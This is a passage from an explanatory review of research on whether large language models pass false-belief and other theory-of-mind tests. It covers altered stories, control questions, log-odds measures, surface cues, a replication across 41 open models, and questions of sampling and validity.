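| John is there when Mark moves the cat | Box | Box |
| John is away, but Mark phones and tells him | Box | Box |
| Mark takes the cat out and puts it back | Basket | Basket |

The task has eight stories, four of which repeat the other four with the basket and the box swapped. The model completes two sentences for each story, one about where the cat is and one about where John will look, and solves the task only if all 16 completions are right. Half the tasks follow this pattern. The other half resemble the Smarties task: Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the controls for these tasks, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells Sam what the bag contains.

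The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 30 of the 40 tasks: 18 of the 20 about labelled containers and 12 of the 20 about moved objects. Two slightly older OpenAI models solved eight each, and most of the other models solved none. Even where GPT-4 passed, some of its completions were wrong. In the story where Sam had looked inside the bag, 11.5% of 1,000 completions still had Sam telling a friend that it was full of chocolate.

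### What guessing or a fixed rule would score

If a model always gives the cat's location correctly but answers the question about John by a method that ignores his beliefs, its score will depend heavily on the controls.

| Method | Right on the false-belief story and its reverse | Right on all eight stories | Tasks solved without controls | Tasks solved with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the cat's first place | 2 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 100% | 0% |
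| Name the cat's present place | 0 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 1 of 2 on average | 4 of 8 on average | 25% | 0.4% |

The last row follows from (1/2)² = 1/4 and (1/2)⁸ = 1/256. A model that guessed by coin toss would solve about ten of 40 tasks without the controls and probably none with them. Kosinski required all the answers to be right because, as the second row shows, a model that always reports where the cat actually is would answer 75% of the questions about John correctly.

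One of the older models, davinci-003 from November 2022, behaved partly like the first row. It solved 90% of the original stories, 60% after Kosinski revised them, and 20% when it also had to pass the controls. GPT-4 fell from 95% on the original stories to 75% on the final version, a score that neither guessing nor a single fixed rule explains.

A model might pass the tasks about moved objects by following a rule with exceptions. These tasks all use the same three controls, in which the character is present for the move, hears about it, or has nothing to be wrong about. The model could name the object's first location unless it found one of these cues. The infant studies had the same problem, because critics could always extend a rule to cover the latest control. To test for such a rule, researchers need to change the stories in ways its exceptions do not cover.

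The comparison with children is also awkward. Kosinski compared GPT-4's 75% with the average for six-year-olds from the meta-analysis by Wellman, Cross and Watson, but the children in those studies got credit for each question separately. On the curve from that meta-analysis, a six-year-old answers about 93% of single questions correctly. If the errors were independent, such a child would get eight in a row right only a little over half the time.

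### The transparent bag and the man who moved the cat

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) appeared in the same month as Kosinski's first preprint. Ullman altered two of the stories in four ways each and gave the altered versions to davinci-003, then the best-performing model, which had passed the originals.

In the original story, Sam cannot see inside a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", so she should believe the label. Ullman changed the bag to transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she should believe the bag contains popcorn, despite the label. When asked to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

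A second, less direct prompt said that Sam is delighted to have found the bag and loves eating something, and the model favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. This conflicts with its answer to the first prompt, although both depend on the same belief. Ullman had at first reported a failure on both prompts, but later found that a stray double space in the story had made "chocolate" the more likely word on the second.

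The other alteration keeps the cat's movements the same, but John and Mark both come back and the question is about Mark. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so he should think it is there. The model gave a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket. When asked where he would look for it, the model gave 54% to the basket and 43% to the box. Answering correctly requires keeping track of who did what, but no knowledge of plastic or glass. Ullman also added that neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away. A careful reader might therefore wonder whether the cat had moved again, but would still have no reason to expect it in the basket.

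Ullman argued that a few failures like these should count for more than many successes. If a machine got a hundred simple multiplications right and then failed completely on 213 × 261, people would suspect that it had memorised the simple answers, not conclude that it had learned 99% of multiplication.

Kosinski replied that eight stories built from two tasks do not show how often a model fails, and that a model can fail for reasons other than an inability to track beliefs. Poor children once failed an item on an intelligence test because they did not know the word "regatta", and davinci-003 may likewise have failed because it did not understand transparency.

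The two arguments concern different claims. A few failures don't refute the claim that a model sometimes works out what a character believes. The claim that it has a general method for doing so depends on whether it fails now and then, as a person does in mental arithmetic, or every time a story changes in a certain way.

### Alterations in larger numbers

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) applied Ullman's alterations to all of Kosinski's original stories wherever the alterations fitted, producing a set of 183 questions. The table compares GPT-4's scores on the stories about moved objects with those of a model that always names the object's original location.

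| Story | GPT-4 | "First place" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original false-belief story | 97.5% | 100% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 83.3% | 0% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 68.8% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 0% | 0% |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 failed the last two kinds of story every time, but it was not simply naming the first place, or it would have failed the second and third kinds too. Its answers usually took account of what a character had heard or done, but never of what a character could see on returning to the room when the reader had to infer this from the containers. Kosinski's controls had stated outright that the character looked inside or was present for the move.

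An older model, davinci-002, did better than GPT-4 on three of these alterations, scoring 66.7% on the transparent containers, 71.4% on the objects placed on top and 93.8% on the question about the mover. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why newer models might do worse. The first is that people rarely write down what is obvious, and a story in which someone looks for an object where it plainly is would be dull, so training text may lead a model to expect a surprise. The second is that later training to be helpful may lead a model to treat every detail as important, including a label that the character cannot read.

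Shapira and colleagues also tested 15 models on six kinds of social reasoning task, and none did well on all of them. In one set of Sally-Anne-style stories, GPT-3.5 answered about 70% of questions correctly overall but only 46% of those about false beliefs. The researchers concluded that the models' abilities were real but not robust. They also proposed a strict standard, under which a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general.

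### People given the same stories

Ullman and Shapira's team assumed that people would pass the altered stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues tested this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) by giving such alterations to 757 people, one story each, as well as to the models. GPT models did poorly again, but people also failed on half of the alterations.

This undermines the strict standard, because many adults would lack theory of mind by that measure, but it does not show that people and models fail for the same reason. Strachan and colleagues point out that the alterations also change the physical scene. Someone who answers wrongly may be following the familiar script without updating the character's belief, or may not have considered what transparency implies.

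The altered stories were a side experiment in a study that compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with people on five kinds of test. On ordinary false-belief stories, people and all three models scored close to 100%. GPT-4 beat people on irony, hints and a set of stories about misleading or non-literal remarks. It did worse than people only on faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing a relevant fact. In one faux pas story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that the curtains in Jill's new house are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. The last question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new.

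The expected answer is no. The GPT models usually replied that the story did not provide enough information, and only 2 of 349 responses said that the speaker did know. The researchers considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, they might produce several possibilities without ranking them, or they might identify the most likely answer but avoid committing to it, perhaps because their developers had trained them to be cautious about facts.

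The researchers then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know. With this type of question, GPT-4 answered every item correctly. It had scored low on the original question because it did not commit to an answer, so that question alone would have understated what it could infer.

LLaMA2-70B outscored people on the faux pas test, with 100% in all but one session. But the right answer was always that the speaker did not know, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get full marks. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker did not know, suggested that the speaker knew, or gave no indication. People and both GPT models shifted their answers accordingly, but LLaMA2-70B's answers did not differ significantly between the version with no indication and the one suggesting that the speaker knew. Its high score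 was therefore probably due largely to a bias towards attributing ignorance.

Without these follow-ups, the test would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. In both cases the researchers found the cause by changing one feature of the task at a time and making a separate prediction for each explanation. Simply counting failures on altered stories cannot show what caused them.

### Overlap with the training data

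If a model's training text included a test, the model could have benefited by memorising the wording and answer of a particular story, or by learning the general pattern of such stories and how they end.

Newly written stories address the concern that models have memorised the wording of published tests. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the first versions of Kosinski's stories in August 2021, and the models' training data stopped before September of that year. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report the criticism that GPT-4 had probably seen the published tests in training. That is likely, but memorised wording cannot account for its scores, because Strachan and colleagues wrote new items for every published test they used, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as on the originals. Keller and Eisenmann also note that GPT-4 scored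 about ten percentage points below people on another test built from scratch.

Learned patterns are harder to rule out, because a story that replaces the marble with a cake keeps the same structure. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter responding to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call for tasks with radically different patterns, not just new details. They suspect that developers may have trained newer models directly on false-belief tasks. If so, they argue, a model should attribute false beliefs to characters who have none whenever a story resembles the standard test, as when a container is transparent and the character can see inside.

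GPT-4's score of zero on transparent containers fits this prediction, but it could also have causes other than direct training. A model that had read many stories with surprising endings might make the same mistake. So would a model that did not connect a container being transparent with a person seeing what is inside. Some people also made this mistake.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model was trained on similar stories, because companies do not publish their training data. Shapira and colleagues argue that without access to that data, nobody can test the claim that theory of mind emerged on its own. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training included material from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, and one of the six kinds of task in Shapira and colleagues' study came from that collection. Kosinski accepts that models have been trained on similar stories but does not think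 this counts against them, since children also seem to learn about minds partly from stories.

Altered stories have the same weakness once they are public. Ullman declined to supply a systematic set for this reason, and apologised in a footnote for probably making things harder for future researchers.

### Reasoning models

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote new stories on Ullman's principles. In one, the bag of popcorn becomes a see-through shoe box that contains toys and has "nike shoes" on its label. They tested four reasoning models from 2025, and also ran one of them, Anthropic's Claude, with its reasoning switched off. All of them got full marks on the ordinary Sally-Anne test, and only Grok 3 mini slipped on a harder version about what one character thinks another believes.

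The researchers scored each answer together with the reasoning behind it, giving full, half or no credit. The percentages here are averages of these scores on seven alterations, with two questions for each.

| Model | Five of the alterations | Object moved between see-through containers | Object moved from one container's lid to another's | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 100% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
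| GPT-5 | 85% | 50% | 0% | 68% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90% | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| Claude, reasoning off | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Reasoning seems to help, most clearly when Claude is compared with and without it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes the label himself and then reads "nike shoes" on it. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer and explained it correctly, which earned half credit. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the model already had what it needed to solve the problem but didn't do so reliably. In their view, training a model to reason makes it more reliable but doesn't give it a new kind of social understanding.

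The study is small, with one story for each alteration. Developers have since released stronger models, so the near-total failures in two of the columns may no longer hold. GPT-4 showed a very similar pattern in 2023, failing the same two kinds of story and doing much better on the others.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two alterations require the reader to picture the scene. But the shoe box is also see-through, and the reasoning models almost always gave the right answer about its contents. The wording may explain the difference. The shoe-box story states that "you can see what is inside", while the story about the see-through containers leaves the reader to infer this and adds that the character does not know what happened while he was away.

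The team also reprints results from a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that are less favourable to reasoning. These results come from reworded Sally-Anne-style stories in which some characters are mistaken and others are not.

| Model | Reasoning effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
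| o3-mini | Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini | High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1 | Low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1 | High | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

As OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned for longer, its accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on true-belief questions fell by as much, so its average did not change. A test without true-belief controls would have shown only the improvement. The model had become more likely to answer that characters were mistaken, much like the four- and five-year-olds who pass the false-belief task but fail its control. The larger o1 improved with more reasoning, though it still got about half of the true-belief questions wrong.

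A model can also answer a question correctly once and fail a slightly different version. If it has a 97% chance of being right on any one version, and its errors are independent, it will get five versions in a row right only 86% of the time. A model with a single score near 100% can therefore still be quite unreliable across versions.

FANToM, a test of beliefs that requires this kind of consistency, uses conversations in which some speakers miss part of what is said. Kim and colleagues reported that the reasoning model o1-preview answered every question about a conversation correctly in 44% of cases, compared with 11% for GPT-4o.

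### What makes an alteration fair

An altered story is meant to be one that anyone who tracks beliefs would get right, but each change may also make other demands on the reader. To answer correctly about the transparent bag, a reader has to know that people can see through clear plastic, infer that Sam looks at the popcorn as well as the label, and assume that Sam recognises it, before working out what Sam believes.

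Pi, Jones and colleagues tried to separate these steps in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024). They made small changes to the transparent-container story, each aimed at one possible reason for failure. They found that models often failed to infer that a character who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, many of the errors disappeared when the researchers spelled out such implications. This suggests that the models could often infer a character's belief when the story stated what the character had perceived.

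But stating in the text that Sam recognises the popcorn nearly gives away the answer, and a model could succeed by repeating it. Shapira and colleagues warn that such extra guidance can become like the cues that Clever Hans's questioners unwittingly gave him. Theory of mind also includes inferring what people believe from what they can see, so a model that needs help with that inference has a gap in its social reasoning, even if it represents beliefs well.

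Some altered stories also have debatable answers. In the one by de Haan and colleagues that every model failed, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is away. Adu comes back and enters the room, not knowing what happened in his absence. The model must complete the sentence "Adu will look for the flower on the". The researchers expect "suitcase", because Adu can see the flower there as soon as he comes in. But a reader could reasonably think that Adu heads for the chest first, or that someone who can already see a flower does not need to look for it. Ullman's version says that John looks around the room, but the newer story has no such sentence. De Haan and colleagues did not test their stories on people, so nobody knows how many would have answered "suitcase".

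Developmental psychologists dealt with similar problems in the Sally-Anne task, and their solutions also apply to tests of language models. The most important is to give people the same wording and to drop or rewrite any story whose answer they disagree on. A control question, like the one about where the marble really is, can separately test the demand that an alteration adds, for example by asking whether Sam can see what is in the bag.

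Including a change that should not affect the answer also helps. For example, an added sentence can say that the bag is made of thick brown paper, which leaves "chocolate" as the correct answer. A model that tracks what Sam can see will change its answer for clear plastic but not for paper. A model that is just disrupted by unfamiliar sentences may get both wrong, while one that follows the usual script will answer "chocolate" each time.

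### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

Even with fair stories, researchers can disagree about what a model has to do to pass. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), by Hu, Sosa and Ullman, attributes much of the dispute to researchers asking different questions. Some ask whether models behave as people do, while others ask whether models arrive at answers by the same process as people.

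The same result can count differently depending on whether a model is meant to match people's behaviour or their computation. Suppose most people, misled by the familiar plot, expect Sam to believe the label on a transparent bag. A model that makes the same mistake has matched their behaviour, but whether it has matched their computation depends on why it made the mistake. The review also cites a finding that GPT-4 outperforms people on stories with six layers of nested beliefs, of the kind "Ann thinks that Ben knows that Carl wants". In a sense, a model that does better than people fails to match their behaviour, and it may be using a different process.

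The distinction also helps in assessing the complaint that critics hold models to a standard people do not meet. The complaint is a valid objection to treating any single failure as decisive, and the results from the 757 people in Strachan's experiment are good evidence for it. When an adult misreads a story about a plastic bag, psychologists do not conclude that the adult has no concept of belief.

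Ullman argues that a false-belief test can be valid for children without being convincing when a machine passes it. Children have heard far less language than a model reads in training, so they have had much less chance to pick up the right answers from language alone. Researchers also have independent grounds for thinking that one child's mind works much like another's. They have few such grounds for a language model, so they have to rely more on its errors and the controls it passes.

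Kosinski answers that people never verify each other's inner processes either, and in practice judge by behaviour. Behaviour may be enough for predicting how a model will act, provided it holds up when the story changes. But even perfect scores on altered stories would not show whether the model keeps a record of what Sam thinks, because a sufficiently detailed rule could produce the same scores.

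## Word probabilities, surface cues and a replication across 41 models

In most of the tests with altered stories, researchers scored what a model wrote. They can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two locations as the next word. This is the closest equivalent to looking time in a language model, because it involves no question, doesn't require the model to produce an answer, and gives a number that can shift slightly between versions of a story. Many things besides belief affect both measures.

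### Log odds

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) used this measure with GPT-3 in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* In one of their stories, Sean puts a book in a box and takes a sweater from a basket. Anna then moves the book to the basket. In the true-belief version, Sean watches the move and then goes to the kitchen. In the false-belief version, he goes to the kitchen first and misses the move. In both versions, he comes back wanting to read, and the passage stops at "Sean goes to get the book from the".

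The measure compares the place where the book started with the place where it ended up:

log odds = ln *p*(box) − ln *p*(basket) = ln(*p*(box) / *p*(basket)).

A positive number means "box" is more likely than "basket", and a negative number means the reverse. The right answer is therefore positive in the false-belief version and negative in the true-belief version. The probabilities below are invented, and each model assigns the remaining probability to other words, such as "shelf".

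| Imaginary model | Version | *p*(box) | *p*(basket) | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | False belief | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| A | True belief | 0.05 | 0.40 | −2.08 |
| B | False belief | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| B | True belief | 0.05 | 0.40 | −2.08 |

When Sean has seen the move, the log odds are lower by 3.18 for model A and by 1.39 for model B. Trott and colleagues count a model as sensitive to the character's knowledge if its log odds shift reliably in this direction. To be accurate, a model must also give the correct word the higher probability. Model A does this in both versions, but model B favours the basket in both, so it scores 50% even though it is sensitive. In some repetitions of the helping task, infants also showed sensitivity while favouring the same response in both versions.

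### Surface cues

Several features of a text can move the log odds whatever Sean believes:

- *Order of mention.* A model may favour the place that the passage names first, or the one it names last.
- *Number of mentions.* A word that has already appeared several times is more likely to appear again.
- *Word frequency and length.* "Box" is a more common word than "basket". A model may also split a long word into pieces, and multiplying their probabilities tends to give a lower total.
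- *The verb.* "Sean thinks the book is in the" may lead to different words from "Sean goes to get the book from the".

These cues raise the same problem as novelty does in the infant studies. Researchers noticed it before large language models existed. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), Le, Boureau and Nickel showed in 2019 that flaws in earlier question-answering tests of belief let neural networks succeed with superficial shortcuts.

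A fixed preference for one word is the easiest cue to deal with. Let *c* be the model's preference for "box" for reasons unrelated to Sean, and *s* the effect of what Sean has seen. The log odds are then *c* + *s* in the false-belief version and *c* − *s* in the true-belief version. Subtracting the second from the first cancels *c* and leaves 2*s*. For model B, *c* is −1.39 and *s* is 0.69. The belief effect is real but too small to overcome the preference for "basket", so it can show up in the log odds without showing up in accuracy.

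This subtraction works only if the two versions are alike in other respects. Trott and colleagues therefore named each place exactly twice in every passage and varied four features independently: whether the character saw the move, which place came first, which came last, and whether the final sentence used "thinks" or an action such as "goes to get". That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios, or 192 passages. Any rule that ignores what the character saw then scores 50%:

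| Rule | False-belief passages | True-belief passages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the place where the object started | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Name the place where the object is now | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Name the place mentioned first | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Name the place mentioned last | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Name the more common word | *x* | 100% − *x* | 50% |
| After "thinks", name the starting place; otherwise name the present one | 50% | 50% | 50% |

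In the fifth row, *x* depends on how often the starting place has the more common name. A rule that counts mentions performs at chance because the counts are always equal.

Balancing cannot remove every cue, because the passage has to tell the reader whether Sean saw the move. A model could get every passage right without tracking who believes what, by naming the starting place whenever someone is "away" and the present place whenever someone "watches". Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested for this by changing the name in the last sentence from Sean to Anna. Anna moved the book herself, so what Sean saw should make no difference. But OLMo 2 13B, the model that did best on the original passages, gave the starting place a higher probability for Anna when Sean had missed the move. At least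 part of its sensitivity therefore comes from something looser than a record of what each character believes.

### GPT-3 and 613 people

The version of GPT-3 in the first study, text-davinci-002, gave the right word the higher probability in 143 of the 192 passages (74.5%). Its log odds clearly depended on what the character had seen (χ² = 18.6; the threshold for significance in a single test is 3.84). They also depended on surface cues. GPT-3 favoured the starting place more when the passage mentioned it first, and more still when the last sentence used "thinks". Which place the passage mentioned last made no significant difference. If the researchers had always mentioned the box first in false-belief stories and the basket first in true-belief ones, part of the apparent belief effect would have come from word order.

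For comparison, 1,156 people recruited online each read one passage, typed the missing word, and then answered two check questions about where the object had been at the start and at the end. Trott and colleagues excluded 513 people for getting at least one check question wrong, and a few more for other reasons. Of the remaining 613, 82.7% typed the right word.

Humans' lead over GPT-3 depends on this exclusion. Accuracy was 55.8% across all participants and 73.1% among those who typed one of the two locations, slightly below GPT-3. The researchers had good reasons for the exclusion. They had registered the rule in advance, and three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location, which suggests that these people had not read the passage properly. However, GPT-3 also failed at least one check question on 14% of the items, and its 74.5% accuracy includes those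 items, since it was calculated on all 192 passages.

The study was also about how people learn to understand beliefs. Some psychologists think that children learn this partly from language, such as by hearing verbs like "think" and "know". GPT-3 had learned almost entirely from text, so its score suggests how much a learner can pick up from text alone. But GPT-3 was trained on roughly 2,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard, and its log odds still did not fully predict people's answers. People responded more strongly than GPT-3 did to whether the character had seen the move.

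### The same passages and 41 models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used the same 192 passages and compared the models with the same 613 people. The models belonged to five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5.

Of the 41 models, 14 were sensitive to the character's knowledge, all in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above chance. The best models were versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, which reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 in the first study. People scored 82.7%, higher than any of the models.

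Larger models generally did better, gaining about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor further training to follow instructions had a significant effect once the researchers controlled for size. Rivière and colleagues qualify this finding with tests of models at different stages of training. The Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2, performed at chance at every size tested. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite being trained on much more text. Size and training text seem to help only in combination.

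The replication's appendices address two possible reasons for the low scores, test format and model size. Developers train chat models to answer questions rather than finish passages, so Trott and colleagues gave 21 instruction-trained models the same stories as questions. The models' average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve. To examine size, the researchers tested seven more models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, no higher than that of the best smaller models.

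### What "thinks" does to the answer

"Maria thinks the shop is open" suggests that Maria may be wrong, because a speaker who knew the shop was open would more naturally say "Maria knows". Trott and colleagues had noticed that GPT-3 favoured the starting place after "thinks". In the replication they found the same tendency in people, whose odds of naming the starting place were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks". This tendency raises accuracy in false-belief passages, where the starting place is the right answer, and lowers it in true-belief passages.

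The effect of the verb varied widely across the models, and the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of that range. The effect of what the character saw was larger in people than in any of the models. Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could account for people's response to the verb but not for their full sensitivity to what others know. The conclusion about the verb is safer, because one text-trained model is enough to show that text can produce an effect. The other conclusion is less certain because a better model might match people even though none of these 41 did.

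Kouwenhoven and colleagues, a separate team, gave the same passages to 17 open models and found the same pattern. A single average would hide much of the variation in their results for OLMo 2 at the end of its main training stage. Each percentage covers 48 passages.

| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | Average |
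|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% | 57% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% | 73% |

When Sean had watched the book move and the last sentence said what he "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model still favoured the old location about four times out of five. A rule based only on the verb would score 0%, 100%, 100% and 0% across the model's row, so the verb explains much of what this model did, but not all of it, because the rule would average 50% and the model averaged 64%.

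From the smallest model in the table to the largest, accuracy on false-belief passages rose steeply, while accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" fell from 75% to 35%. In a test with only false-belief stories, the largest model would have looked nearly perfect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that crediting a model with theory of mind is fair only if it does equally well whether the character's belief is true or false. In their sample, training models to reason widened the difference between the two verbs.

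### What a study of one model can show

In their first study, Trott and colleagues tested 41 models and found that 14 were sensitive to what characters know. If they had tested only one of those 14, they would have reported that language models have this sensitivity, whereas with some of the other 27 they might have reported no evidence of it. Either report would have been accurate about the model tested but misleading about models in general. Similarly, testing one child 192 times can show precisely how that child performs but reveals little about other children.

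Model size predicts much of the difference between the 14 models that counted as sensitive to the character's knowledge and the 27 that didn't, so the difference is not just luck. Some of the 27 may still have been sensitive to some degree. With 41 tests, about two would reach the usual significance threshold by chance even if no model were sensitive. The researchers therefore used a stricter threshold, and a model outside the 14 needed a χ² of about 9.7 to count as sensitive, instead of the usual 3.84. A model that scored 6 would have counted as sensitive if tested alone, but not in this study. GPT-3 scored 18.6 and would have counted as sensitive in either case.

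For the same reason, 34% (14 out of 41) is not an estimate of how common this sensitivity is among language models. The figure depends on how many small models the researchers included. Leaving out the Pythia family would probably have raised it, and a sample made up only of models like the seven in the appendix would have given 100%.

### What counts as the sample

The sample in ManyBabies 2 was easy to define because each child was a separate person, but researchers studying language models can count at least four different things.

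**Items.** The 192 passages are versions of only 12 scenarios, so they do not provide 192 independent pieces of evidence. If *n* results come in groups of *m*, and results in the same group have a correlation of *r*, they are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent results. With an invented correlation of 0.1 between versions of the same scenario, the 192 passages would be worth 192 / 2.5, or about 77. Running a model on the same passages again does not help, because it gives the same probabilities each time.

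Models from one family share much of their design and training text, and an instruction-trained model usually starts as a copy of the base model listed beside it. In the replication, models from the same family gave similar patterns of log odds. If results within a family had a correlation of 0.5, a figure invented for illustration, 41 models in five families would provide only about as much information as nine independent models.

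Models from different companies are not fully independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers that 71 models gave to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. Similar training text is one likely reason. So if several leading models pass a false-belief test, they may be using the same shortcut, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they track beliefs than it would be if the models were independent.

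*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These correlations don't by themselves show that the models share information, because unexpected outcomes produce similar errors in any two sensible forecasters. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

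Training starts from random parameters and presents the text in a random order, so repeating it would produce a slightly different model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs for each of five small Pythia models. Overall accuracy barely changed from run to run, and only two of the 50 runs stood out. But the runs often disagreed on individual questions. Their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect, which would mean giving the same answer 75% of the time on a test with two equally common answers. A new run of the same model may therefore get a similar average score but fail different stories. These runs can't be used to check the false-belief results, because the models are all smaller than the Pythia models that performed at chance.

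Saving a model slightly earlier or later in training can also change which strengths researchers find. Late in the main training stage of OLMo 2 13B, Rivière and colleagues saw its accuracy jump on false-belief passages without "thinks" and, at the same moments, drop on true-belief passages with "thinks".

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. He points out that researchers have no clear principles for choosing a representative sample of instances. Psychologists can at least say what population they want to describe, such as two-year-olds, even when their samples represent it badly.

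### Repeating a study when the model has gone

A direct replication of the GPT-3 study would give the same model the same passages, which is no longer possible because OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 on 4 January 2024. A user's post on the company's forum, *Old models are already gone*, reproduces the email listing it among the models to be shut down. Other researchers can re-analyse the log odds that Trott and colleagues published, but they cannot test the model on the passage about Anna or try a different verb.

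Other researchers could repeat the 2007 infant study by showing the original videos to new two-year-olds. Once a company withdraws a closed model, though, researchers can no longer test it. Its successor may have a similar name but different training, so a different result could mean either that the first finding was wrong or that the model had changed.

The 2026 study therefore repeats the original test with the same materials and extends it to other models. Some open models matched GPT-3's score and responded to "thinks" in the same way, so the result was not peculiar to GPT-3. The study cannot show whether GPT-3's own score would hold up with new scenarios. Other teams can test open models on new scenarios, but their results may conflict. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 beat the 13-billion one, while Trott and colleagues found the reverse. The two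 teams calculated word probabilities differently and compared different stages of training, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Some developers, including those of OLMo 2, also publish their training text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training text for the 192 passages. They found links to web pages about the test, but the copies of those pages did not contain the passages. OLMo 2 had therefore not memorised the answers, although it could have learned from other stories with a similar plot.

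These false-belief scores come from fairly small open models, apart from GPT-3, a closed model that the researchers tested in 2022, so they do not describe today's strongest systems. Trott and colleagues left the leading closed models out of the replication because companies reveal too little about how they trained them, but thought it plausible that those models would score higher. Researchers can take the same measurement on a closed model only if its developer gives them access to its word probabilities.

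## Whether different measures of the same ability agree

A test can give the same result every time and still not measure what its designers intended. One way to check is to give the same people another test meant to measure the same ability. If both tests measure it, people who do well on one should usually do well on the other. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity.

Two tasks can have the same pass rate without agreeing. Suppose 40 children take two false-belief tasks and 20 pass each:

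| | Pass both | Pass only A | Pass only B | Fail both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agree | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated tasks | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, is (15 × 15 − 5 × 5) / (20 × 20) = 0.5 in the top row. It is zero in the bottom row because children who pass one task are no more likely than the rest to pass the other.

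Tests that ask children directly about false beliefs tend to agree with one another. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018), in *How (not) to measure infant Theory of Mind*, cite several studies in which children's results on verbal tasks that look different correlate at around age four. Theory-of-mind tests as a whole agree less. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, point out that people's performance on one measure often fails to predict how they do on another.

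### How noise hides a relation

A low correlation does not prove that two tests measure different things, because noisy tests correlate poorly with everything, including themselves. A test's reliability, *R*, is the correlation between its scores and the scores from a repeat of the same test. The correlation that researchers observe between tests A and B is roughly

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*R*(A) × *R*(B)).

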